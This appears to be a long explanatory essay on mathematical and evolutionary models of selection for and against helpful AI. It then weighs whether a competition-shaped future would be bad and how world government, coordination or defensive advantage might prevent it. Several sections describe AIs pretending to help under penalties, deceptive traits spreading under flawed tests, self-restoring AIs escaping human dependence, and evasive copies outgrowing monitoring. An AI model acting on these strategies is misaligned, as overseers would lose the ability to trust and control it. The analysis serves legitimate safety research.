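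## Mathematical models of selection for and against helpful AI, 2026

In the market experiments, agents lost accuracy when nobody paid for it. Helpfulness could disappear in the same way if it takes resources that an AI could have used for copying itself. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, suggest that helpfulness might survive as a kind of insurance. An AI that helps people grows more slowly in good times, but people may rescue it after a disaster.

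### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao compare lineages, such as all the copies of one model family. Copies in a lineage have the same weights and often the same data centres, so a single fault can stop all of them. OpenAI, for example, ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem in September 2026. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. In each cycle, a copy either helps people or spends everything on reproduction. The share of copies that help is f_A. (Lo and Zhao call this the "aligned share", but it describes what AIs do, not what they want.)

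Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. A lineage that doubles and then shrinks to a twentieth of its size ends up at a tenth of where it began, though the average of the two multipliers is slightly above 1. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth:

I_A(f_A) = p × log g_1 + (1 − p) × log g_2

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in any cycle. The lineage's size is multiplied by g_1 in a cycle with a failure and by g_2 in a normal one. Each multiplier is an average over helpers and non-helpers:

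g_1 = f_A × x_a1 + (1 − f_A) × x_b1

g_2 = f_A × x_a2 + (1 − f_A) × x_b2

Each x is the average number of copies that one AI leaves, with a for helping and b for not helping. If helpers do better in failures and worse in normal cycles, the share that selection favours is

f_A* = p × x_b2/(x_b2 − x_a2) + (1 − p) × x_b1/(x_b1 − x_a1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

In an invented example, one cycle in ten brings a failure. In the other nine, each helper leaves 1.8 copies and each non-helper leaves 2. In a failure, people restore most of the helpers, which leave 0.8 copies each on average, while non-helpers leave 0.05. Non-helpers leave more copies on average over all cycles, 1.805 compared with 1.70, but a lineage of only non-helpers loses almost all its members in each failure. The table shows how large each lineage becomes if it starts with one copy and has one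 failure in ten cycles.

| Copies per non-helper in a failure | Lineage of non-helpers | Lineage of helpers | Favoured share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26 | 159 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 205 | 159 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 159 | 0 |

Helpers do equally well in every row. Helping stops being worthwhile because non-helpers also recover. For the same reason, helping isn't worthwhile if it only makes humanity richer and better at repairing AIs in general, since competitors would gain just as much from the repairs without contributing to them.

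### Two thresholds

Non-helpers can survive a failure because people restore them by mistake or because they restore themselves. A more detailed version of the formula separates these. People restore a helper with probability s, the accuracy of their targeting, and a non-helper with probability 1 − s. Each AI they restore leaves h_H extra copies. An AI's own ability to recover adds h_A copies, and helping costs a share c of normal output. If people offer nothing except restoration,

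f_A* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

The value of the insurance is p/c. The middle term subtracts the value of mistaken restoration, and the last subtracts the value of self-repair. An increase in either value could explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.10 in the table. If AIs can't restore themselves, targeting accuracy must have dropped from about 94% to 67%. If targeting is perfect, AIs must have become as good at restoring themselves as people are.

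Selection favours some helping only if both of these conditions hold:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

h_A/h_H < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the illustration, where p and c are both 0.1, people need an accuracy above about 66% even if AIs can't restore themselves. If people never make mistakes, self-repair can be up to 1.11 times as effective as human restoration before helping disappears. Rarer failures make both conditions much stricter. With one failure in 50 cycles, accuracy must exceed about 86%, and self-repair must be less than about 20% as effective as human restoration. The favoured share can't exceed p/c, which is 20% in this case.

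People could also reward helpers in normal cycles. If B is the reward as a fraction of an AI's normal output, selection favours helping all the time when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 10% (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough. This case describes today's AIs better than rescue after a disaster, because they spread mostly through customers paying for ordinary work. The thresholds would matter more if people could no longer pay enough to cover the cost of helping them.

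### How both conditions could erode

An AI lineage might protect itself against failures with backups and spare hardware instead of helpers. In the first row of the table, a helper gives up a tenth of its normal output and gains 0.75 extra copies in a failure. If putting that tenth into backups and hardware restored more than 0.75 copies, selection would favour backups alone, and the favoured share of helpers would drop from 0.94 to zero.

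AIs can also become more independent without getting better at self-repair. Suppose that people target their help perfectly and can restore 1,000 copies after each failure, and that one AI in ten can restart itself. With 1,000 AIs, the favoured share of helpers is 0.91. With 5,000, the share falls to 0.55 because human help is spread more thinly. Above about 11,100 AIs, it is zero. Lo and Zhao show that this loss becomes permanent if the number of AIs can keep growing without human help. If it can't, the population stays limited, and helping may return when failures have reduced it.

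Human targeting could disappear too, because it takes effort to find out which AIs really helped. Targeting is a public good, since everyone gains from living with more helpful AIs, including people who never check. Lo and Zhao assume two heritable types of human, one that checks and one that restores AIs at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, those who check are worse off because of the extra effort. They gradually die out, and helping then dies out too.

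Checking can spread if people who check get some extra benefit themselves, but only once enough people already do it. In the illustration, if AIs can't restore themselves and people who check are 95% accurate, selection favours no helping at all until more than about 34% of people check. With one failure in 50 cycles, this threshold is 79%.

Heredity is the least convincing part of this argument. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so people's inherited habits would change far more slowly than AI. But free riding doesn't require heredity. A firm can save money this year by not auditing the AIs it uses, and its competitors may copy it. Free riding is a smaller problem for ordinary services, because a customer who chooses a more helpful AI gets most of the benefit.

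### Enough help for AIs but too little for people

The share of helping that is best for an AI lineage need not be enough for humans. Lo and Zhao assume that AIs which help people raise human population growth and that AIs which don't help lower it. Both effects become stronger as the number of AIs per person rises. If there is no limit to this, humans need a share of helpers above

f_req = β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

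where β₊ is the benefit from helpers and β₋ is the harm from the rest. If the two are equal, more than half of AI activity must help people. With one failure in 50 cycles and a cost of 10%, the favoured share is at most 20%. The human population then shrinks towards zero, provided that AIs can outgrow it without human help.

The result depends heavily on β₋ being positive. If AIs that ignored people did them no harm, humans would survive in this model however few AIs helped. Competition for land and energy is one reason to expect harm, but Lo and Zhao assume the harm rather than deriving it from a model of the economy.

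AIs that only humans can restore can't drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, each failure destroys more of the AIs, which gives humans a chance to recover. If AIs can restore themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, the share of helpers rose above the required level within ten human generations, after which people were safe. In one of these runs, five early failures held the AIs back while the human population grew. In another run, with only one early failure, the AIs multiplied too quickly and humans declined towards zero.

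To see how demanding the requirement is, Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of failure rates, costs, targeting accuracy and required shares. AIs couldn't restore themselves in any of them, and people paid no rewards in normal cycles. The favoured share was high enough in only 2.4% of combinations. A reward worth 20% of normal output raised the proportion of combinations to 36.4%. When Lo and Zhao made all four ranges more favourable at once, that proportion rose to 99.7%. They chose the ranges for illustration, so none of these figures is a probability of human survival.

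### Penalties that favour pretence

While people control which AIs get hardware, they could cut off those that don't help. Lo and Zhao examine what happens if the evaluators make mistakes. In their example, helping reduces an AI's output by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten AIs that don't pretend. The table gives each type's growth relative to an AI that ignores people and faces no penalty.

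| Copies lost to a penalty | Ignores people | Helps | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real help is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weak penalty, ignoring people is still the best strategy. A very harsh penalty hurts the helpers that evaluators misjudge, and pretending to help becomes the best strategy.

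The upper limit exists because pretenders in this model never get caught. If evaluators caught one pretender in ten, pretenders and helpers would be penalized equally often. Helping would then always beat pretending because it takes less effort, and harsh penalties would do no harm. But Lo and Zhao may be too optimistic in assuming that pretending takes more effort than helping. If pretending takes less effort and always works, no penalty makes real help the best strategy.

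Even a successful penalty might have no lasting effect. Suppose penalties end, helping puts an AI at a 5% disadvantage each cycle, failures are rare and people restore AIs at random. After 50 cycles, the number of helpers relative to non-helpers falls to about 8% of its earlier level. Selection can also be much slower. In three simulations where people still favoured helpers to some extent, the share of helpers took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run level.

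In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) also finds a danger in relying on human judgement. In this model, AIs design their successors and people decide which ones get computing power, so the AIs are still domesticated in Boudry's sense. If people reward usefulness but unknowingly reward deception too, selection can push both to their highest attainable levels. This result requires that fitness has an upper limit and that each AI has some chance of producing an exact copy of itself that only ever makes more exact copies.

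Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated tests, which would remove the advantage of fooling human judges but not the advantage of gaming the tests. The model treats deception and capability as independent, and it leaves out how people would respond to deception once they discovered it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that if the test is wrong, generating more variants only brings the AIs to the wrong behaviour sooner.

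### A simulation of evolving "beliefs"

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) uses simulations to study imperfect alignment tests. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its true value to the world. A deceptive belief raises the score but has negative true value. Models with higher scores are more likely to leave copies, which inherit their beliefs. In some versions, mutation also swaps beliefs at random.

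In the simplest version, the outcome depended mainly on how well test scores correlated with true value. With no correlation, about 35% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, and with a perfect correlation none were. Stronger selection made populations settle faster but barely changed their final state.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, one good, one roughly neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% at the end. When it supplied 50%, they made up 55.3%. Some beliefs from the other clusters are also deceptive, so the true starting share in the first case was above 10% and the increase was smaller than it appears.

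Improvements to testing helped most when combined. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when Eicher tried it alone. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognising true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value. Eicher concludes that test scores improved too, but the results show no significant change (p = 0.554).

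The simulation shows that selection on a flawed test can spread harmful traits that nobody intended to reward. It doesn't show how common this is in real AI systems, because Eicher invented the starting distributions. In the simulation, beliefs also act independently, all evaluators are alike, and even a disastrous belief has no direct effect on a model's chance of leaving copies. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed.

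### What the results depend on

In Lo and Zhao's model, helping can serve as insurance only because failures hit the whole lineage at once. If failures struck one copy at a time, only the average number of copies would matter, and non-helpers have the higher average in the illustration. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows the effect in a related model. In 80% of generations, only AIs that put their task first leave copies, and in the other 20%, only AIs that put a rule of conduct first do. If all copies always face the same conditions, selection favours a lineage in which 20% put the rule first. That share falls to about 12% if they face the same conditions only half the time, and to zero if they never do.

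The copies in a lineage must also be able to act differently from one another. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, selection would favour either constant helping or none. In the illustration, helping would then disappear once non-helpers left more than about 0.31 copies in a failure, rather than about 0.42.

Several of the quantities in these models are measurable now, at least roughly:

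- Developers could estimate the cost of helping by comparing the earnings of otherwise similar agents with and without a costly duty to the public.
- Auditors could measure targeting accuracy by giving evaluators a mixture of helpful AIs and pretenders whose true behaviour the auditors already know.
- Safety testers could shut down agents in a closed system and count how many restart without human help.
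- Cloud companies could record how often one fault stops every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao know of no existing record that matches their definition of a shared failure.

Brennan and colleagues also propose an experiment on an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers would reward the model first for following rules and then only for finishing tasks, and measure how soon it starts to break the rules. So far the team has tried this only on very small neural networks. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time after about 21 task-only lessons in each type of situation. Similar networks that trained only on their latest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four lessons.

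The benefit and harm to human population growth are much harder to measure, because no society has yet lived with large numbers of self-sustaining AIs. Lo and Zhao's prediction of human decline depends on both.

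## Whether a world shaped by competition would be bad

Lo and Zhao's models, like the experiments before them, are about which kinds of AI would spread. Whether the resulting world would be bad is a separate question, and people with nearly the same forecast can disagree completely about it.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the loss of almost everything he values. By default, he expects competition to produce beings that want growth for its own sake. Wiblin asked what the figure would be if a lively future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even if Duvenaud didn't find it beautiful. Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%, mostly to cover the risk that a single power would make bad values permanent. His forecast is the same in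 both cases, so most of the gap comes from a value judgement. Part of that judgement concerns people alive now. He would call it close to doom if he, his family and most of humanity died, even if their successors had wonderful lives.

Assadi defines an evolutionary future without saying whether it would be good or bad, and leaves that question to later research. Assadi notes that fitness and goodness may be related, since evolution has produced much of what is good today. But the best possible future could be many times better than a good one. Two people who agree on exactly what a competitive future would contain could therefore still disagree about whether it would be a success or a catastrophe, because one compares it with today and the other with what was possible.

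### Hanson on values that have always changed

Hanson forecasts extreme change but judges it mildly. In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), he predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants. He argues that human desires are a jumble of habits that led to reproduction in past environments, and that a creature that understood the aim behind them could work out what to do in surroundings its ancestors never faced. Political institutions wouldn't prevent this change. Even under a strong world government that controlled reproduction, selection would favour whoever was best at getting permission to reproduce.

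Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He sees only one escape, which is for a civilisation-wide government to stop evolution, and he doesn't think that is worth doing because a civilisation that stopped changing might slowly rot. He later softened the forecast a little in *More On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, where he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary whose stated values serve mainly to make a good impression. Our descendants might therefore keep professing nobler aims while some deeper part of their minds pursued reproduction.

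Hanson's reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias explains why he can accept this. Hardly anyone insists that future people share our taste in clothes. At the other extreme, the bare wish to reproduce would survive almost any amount of competition. Alexander wants to preserve something in between, and Hanson sees no reason why everyone should agree with Alexander about which level to preserve. If people got so used to text that they stopped talking, and music became a minor interest of the few who still listened to sounds, the others would enjoy art in other forms. Hanson doesn't find this terrible enough to justify gambling on an AI ruler.

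The example is mild, because people lose music but keep art. Bostrom's scenarios, in which nobody is left to enjoy anything, involve a loss at every level except the last. Someone who doesn't mind losing music could still object to those scenarios.

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) also argues that the usual reasons for fearing AI would be reasons to fear our human descendants too. Hanson was responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk. As Hanson summarises it, they argue that selection or training tells us little about what a mind will want later, and that joyful minds are rare, so future AIs will probably contain little of value. Hanson replies that selection and culture will change our biological descendants as well. He also thinks that joy is probably common, and that a mind's training offers some clues to what it will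 want. When some people objected that AIs will change faster than humans, he answered that the calendar time a change takes matters less than how much the creatures involved experience along the way.

People disagree about how much human values have changed. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes a debate between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace suggested that people's practical values change a lot, while a core, such as the wish to be happy, stays much the same. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

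A more basic objection is that a value doesn't become right by spreading. In Overcoming Bias' *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson says it makes less sense to treat morality as independent of evolution now that we know each culture's morals evolved. A reader pointed out that cultures also learned physics through cultural evolution, yet nobody thinks the laws of physics depend on it. The reader is right that how people came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. But this doesn't refute Hanson's more modest claim that anyone who wants their values to outlast them needs to work out which values selection will favor.

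Hanson now seems more worried about too little selection than too much. In *When Culture Stops Evolving*, an episode of the podcast Over the Mountains, he argues that selection used to keep cultures suited to reality, but the conditions for it have failed over the past three centuries, partly because cultures have become less diverse.

### Would the ancient Greeks approve of us?

Hanson reminds his critics that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that this proves very little, since nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. If we created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad we hadn't forced our values on them.

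He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad once they had thought it through. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Suppose we could explain to him why nobody is by nature another person's property, and he came to agree. If he had somehow prevented later generations from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks human values changed mostly through competition and chance rather than reasoning. If he is right, the Greeks would still be horrified by us after careful reflection, and we should expect our descendants to horrify us in the same way. Carlsmith asks why anyone should call that good.

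Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. If so, the history of values is more encouraging than Hanson suggests, but it is also weaker evidence for competition, because some of the improvement came from people changing their minds for good reasons. A future shaped only by selection would lack that safeguard.

Hanson has also described attempts to shape future minds as brainwashing. Carlsmith disagrees, and imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral rules. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. (He accepts that present methods of training AI don't create a mind from scratch and raise more serious worries of this kind.)

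Carlsmith doesn't think this removes all the discomfort about control, and he shares some of it. But a person can try to prevent a future of paperclips without making today's opinions permanent. In another essay in the same series, he stresses that our values include tolerance and pluralism, so someone who shaped the future by them would have reason to leave room for others.

### Kindness that competition produced

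In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully that harsh competition may not destroy everything of value, since it produced creatures with our values. For most of their history, humans and their ancestors lived under Malthusian conditions. Groups whose members helped one another and punished cheats did better than groups that fought among themselves, and much of what we call kindness, honour or justice grew out of this. Other animals have evolved cooperation independently many times, so perhaps a society of AIs would too.

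Competition doesn't always make everything alike either. Many kinds of plankton coexist even though they compete for the same light in water that is much the same over huge distances. Millidge explains this by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. In a market, for example, the more popular a trading strategy becomes, the more a rival can gain by beating it. Suppose a new strategy beats only the most popular one. It wins four out of five encounters if 80% of traders use the popular strategy, but only one in ten if 10% do.

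Millidge thinks that freedom from competition wouldn't protect good values, because values would then drift at random, mostly towards things nobody would admire. One reader agreed but said that nothing reliably produces goodness, including competition. Millidge largely accepted this, replying that competition can produce goodness, and did in our case, but that the cooperation it produces needn't include humans.

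Human kindness evolved mainly among beings of roughly similar power, who could help or harm one another. Another reader suggested considering how humans have treated other species. People protect some animals that can't repay them, but they also slaughter tens of billions of farmed animals every year. If AIs become as much more powerful than people as people are than chickens, how people treat animals is more relevant than how neighbours in a village treat each other.

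Millidge also listed ways in which AIs might differ from the creatures that evolved our morals. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether a theft would go unpunished. An AI that could work this out might cooperate only until it would gain more by betraying others. If AIs could read one another's minds, they would have less need for trust, and if they could merge, they might not need to cooperate as separate agents at all. Large differences in power would also weaken the incentive to cooperate, though an AI stronger than any other agent might still be weaker than all the others combined.

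This suggests that some human kindness is a by-product of our limitations. A reader of the talk distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. Someone who cooperates out of habit may take longer to betray an ally than someone who calculates, but the reader saw no real friendship in either case. Humans also evolved to care about friends for their own sake, so competition can evidently produce that kind of caring. The human example gives fairly good reason to expect cooperation among AIs that can help or hurt one another, but much less reason to expect them to care about anyone for their own sake, or about people who have nothing to offer.

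### When two things that go together come apart

Many fears about competition rest on a general argument about optimisation. Two qualities may go together in every case people have seen, but pushing one of them as far as it will go means searching far beyond those cases, where the connection may no longer hold. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

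The market experiment with arithmetic suggests how this could happen. Longer answers were more accurate in that experiment, so a market that paid by the word would at first have favoured careful agents and raised accuracy. Later, it would have favoured agents that padded their answers.

Carlsmith sets out the most pessimistic form of the argument. He says that once a measure loses its connection to what is good, you can't tell how good a world is from its having the highest possible score on that measure. Such a world would probably be as worthless as a random arrangement of matter. He doesn't regard this as a proof, because somebody still has to explain when and why the connection breaks.

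Suppose that usefulness and goodness both follow bell curves across possible worlds, with a correlation of 0.8 that holds even at the extremes. If someone picks the most useful of a million worlds, its goodness will on average be 80% as far above the ordinary level as that of the best world. An imperfect correlation therefore makes the outcome somewhat worse, but it leads to a nearly worthless future only if the correlation is much weaker among the most useful worlds.

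Carlsmith also tests the argument on humans. People who want to maximise happiness and people who want to minimise suffering agree about most everyday decisions, but given unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Yudkowsky has written that a future spent repeating a single perfect experience would be worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it. If every small difference in values is fatal, nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that changes their mind.

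Few people would accept that conclusion, and Carlsmith thinks it shifts attention from values to the balance of power. People with different values already live together tolerably well, partly because none of them can rearrange the universe. One reader added that if it were always bad to have more agents with different values, ordinary population growth would be bad too.

A balance of power isn't enough to make a future good. Carlsmith imagines many AIs that trade and fight, including one that wants only staples and another that wants only thumbtacks. No dictator has emerged, but this future may still contain nothing of value. He concludes that agents with good values need at least enough power to protect what they care about.

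### What a locust world would contain

Whether competition preserves a good depends on how much an agent would lose by giving it up. Suppose a worker has 16 waking hours a day, and each hour of leisure makes the remaining hours 10% more productive. With h hours of leisure, output is (16 − h) × (1 + 0.1h), which is highest when h is 3. A worker who takes the eight hours they would like produces about 15% less than that, and one who takes none produces about 5% less. Competition would therefore cut leisure to three hours but no further. If an hour of leisure raised productivity by 6% instead, the most productive amount would be zero, so a small change in how useful leisure is can decide whether any of it survives.

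In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith considered which goods a world full of locust-like agents would contain. He expects intelligence, advanced technology and growing knowledge, because the agents would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outthink their rivals. An audience member asked whether a mindless blight could spread just as well. Carlsmith thought this was possible, but that it would probably struggle against clever opponents.

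Whether competition would preserve consciousness is harder to judge. Perhaps every mind that has a detailed model of itself and the world and can examine its own thoughts is conscious. In that case, an agent couldn't lose consciousness without losing abilities it needs to compete, so optimising for power would preserve it. But if consciousness depends on the particular way brains work, a more efficient design might do the same jobs without it. Nobody knows which is right. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough to make the world good, since conscious workers could be miserable.

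Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure. Pleasure might be linked to getting what one wants, and locusts would still want things and often get them. But an agent could presumably register a success and move on without enjoying it. Some people hope that beauty would survive because efficient things, like gazelles, tend to be elegant. Carlsmith offers missiles and factories as counterexamples, since he doesn't find missiles very beautiful and thinks factories are only all right.

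Cooperation is more likely to survive because it is directly useful, but perhaps only as trade and alliances, without any concern for the weak. Friendship would survive only if agents that cared about their allies were more reliable, or more visibly reliable, than agents that cooperated out of calculated self-interest.

A locust world might at least be varied. Much of the horror of a universe full of paperclips comes from its sameness, and Carlsmith thinks endless competition could instead produce something like an ecosystem, where new strategies keep appearing. Another member of the audience suggested that it might contain valuable things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith replied that any specific thing is unlikely to turn up by accident, unless what is valuable is somehow connected to what brings power.

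Carlsmith compares such a world to wild nature, which has variety and beauty but also a great deal of fighting and pain. People already disagree about nature. He thinks a locust world might turn out all right, but that people shouldn't simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

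## Coordination and regulation as ways to prevent it

Premise 4 of the objection says that nothing stops the agents that grow fastest. Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could keep competition from deciding the future:

- A world government could ban practices that would otherwise give an advantage.
- Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to avoid such practices together.
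- Defence could be so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors.

When farming spread, hardly anyone had any of these protections. No Stone Age authority could have banned farming, and thousands of scattered bands couldn't have negotiated a treaty. The exceptions were people on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, who probably kept hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't yet cross the sea to reach them.

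### A government of the whole world

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a body that successfully claims the only right to use force within a territory. A world government, the most familiar form of Bostrom's singleton, would do this everywhere that people or their successors live, including in space. It could forbid unlimited copying, for example, without any outside country getting ahead by allowing it.

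Bostrom expected a singleton because human societies have grown over time. That growth is some reason to expect a world government, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing international bodies rely on mild rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds developing nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it can't use force against them.

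One country might also conquer the rest if its economy grew much faster. Suppose it starts with 15% of the world economy, about the share of China or the United States in Assadi's estimate. To reach 95%, its economy would have to become about 108 times larger relative to everyone else's. If AI let it double its output every year while the others took ten years to double theirs, this would take about seven and a half years. Even then, weaker countries with nuclear weapons might be able to resist. And if several countries sped up together, none would gain a decisive lead.

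A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the time that remains for life on Earth. Assadi thinks AGI might help it last. Human governments change course partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them. AGI officials wouldn't age, and engineers could restore an earlier version of any official whose goals had drifted.

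Assadi would say humanity had chosen its future even if only one group of people picked the goals. So avoiding an evolutionary future doesn't guarantee one that most people would like.

### Agreements without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that only the state could protect a shared resource, either by managing it or by turning it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often protect shared resources without either. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited fishing licences and divided their waters into spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced these rules themselves. Countries have also protected shared resources without a world government, for example when they agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying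 the ozone layer.

Alanya's fishers had two advantages that AI developers lack. They could see one another's boats, but outsiders can't see how many copies of an AI a data centre is running. Also, no fisher could have taken over the whole coast by cheating for a season.

Negotiations often fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. Assadi illustrates this with war, which wastes lives and wealth that both sides could save by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each $10 billion. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects to gain $50 billion from a war and B expects $30 billion. Any division that gives A between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both.

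Now suppose A has a secret weapon and knows it has an 80% chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 50%. A won't accept less than $70 billion and B won't offer more than $60 billion, so they fight. A treaty to limit the copying of AIs could fail in the same way if one developer privately expected to win the race.

A could reveal its weapon, but B might then find a way to counter it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast technological progress would force on people, suggests that each side could instead send an AI negotiator that knows its secrets. The negotiators would agree on a deal and then forget everything else. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone ever builds them, could also show how determined a leader is. But the same progress might produce better liars, and Assadi thinks it is much too early to be confident about whether lie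 detection will outpace deception.

Countries that know the same facts may still not trust each other to keep an agreement. If B hands over 60% of the territory, A becomes stronger and can later take the rest. Companies avoid this problem by signing contracts that courts enforce, but no court can compel a powerful state. Countries could instead pay a large deposit, which they would lose if they broke the agreement. If secretly running extra AIs would earn a country $30 billion, and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than $60 billion to deter cheating. Deposits work less well if cheating might win permanent control of the world, because no country could afford a large enough one.

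Rivals might also work together to build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement even if their makers later regret it. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi describes a discouraging test from 2015, a programming contest in which entrants had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly let one side cheat. The winning program altered how much of the data it analysed, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

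Some writers expect AGIs to cooperate almost perfectly because they could show one another their code. Assadi doubts this, since AGIs that resemble today's neural networks might not understand their own code much better than we understand our brains.

Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things. Better social science might settle many political disputes that are really about facts. If people can discover moral truths, or if careful reflection leads everyone to similar values, other disputes might fade too. None of this would help much with AIs that had no interest in moral questions.

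### When defenders have the advantage

If defence takes a small enough share of income, communities don't need to coordinate. A community that can protect itself with a tenth of its income can spend the rest on leisure or art, however fast its neighbours grow. It could also compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe and relax afterwards, as in the patience reply.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some reasons to expect this in space. Attackers would have to travel enormous distances, and they would have less to gain because trade and communication between stars are slow. Defenders could also surround a star system with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything that arrived at close to the speed of light. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely.

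Such protection can be temporary, as the Andamanese found when better ships eventually brought outsiders to their islands. A secure border also doesn't prevent competition inside it. If a million agents with separate property share a star system, those that reinvest the most will still outgrow the others. The system would need its own government or agreement to prevent this.

### How likely all three are to fail

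Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't give probabilities for these conditions, so the ones in the table are invented. Each is the chance that a condition holds if those to its left have failed.

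| World government | Strong coordination | Strong defensive advantage | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| 63% | 63% | 63% | 5% |
| 78% | 78% | 78% | 1% |

To put the risk at 5% or less, someone must be fairly confident about all three conditions or very confident about at least one. A 95% chance of a world government would be enough by itself.

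The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail, which may be too strong. Technology might keep changing too fast for selection to catch up, or competition might lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway. If an evolutionary future is only 60% likely when all three conditions fail, the 21% in the table drops to about 13%.

The true figure could also be higher, because a condition can hold without helping. A world government might allow unlimited copying, or collapse after a century. If at least one condition holds in the remaining 79% of cases but doesn't help in a quarter of them, the total rises from 21% to about 41%.

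Assadi also accounts for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. If that chance is 20%, the 21% falls to about 17%. None of these figures is the probability of value erosion, since an evolutionary future need not be bad.

### Central control over copying

Some proposals would restrain competition without a full world government. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the scientists who warned about evolvable AI want its reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

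*Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of robots that evolve, describes how this could work for machines with bodies. New robots would come only from one or a few reproduction centres. The staff could limit how many they built each day, test each robot before releasing it and stop the process with a kill switch. Software is much harder to confine because anyone with a model's files and enough hardware can copy it, so a central authority would have to monitor data centres worldwide.

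The scientists insist on complete control because partial control favours the AIs that are best at escaping it. Suppose that 1% of AIs are evasive, and a monitoring system stops 99.9% of unauthorised copies of ordinary AIs but only 99% of copies of evasive ones. About 9% of the copies that get through are evasive. If these copies multiply and face the same system again, the evasive share rises to half after the second round and 91% after the third. The system still stops at least 99 copies in every 100, so it may keep the total small, but the copies it misses become harder to catch.

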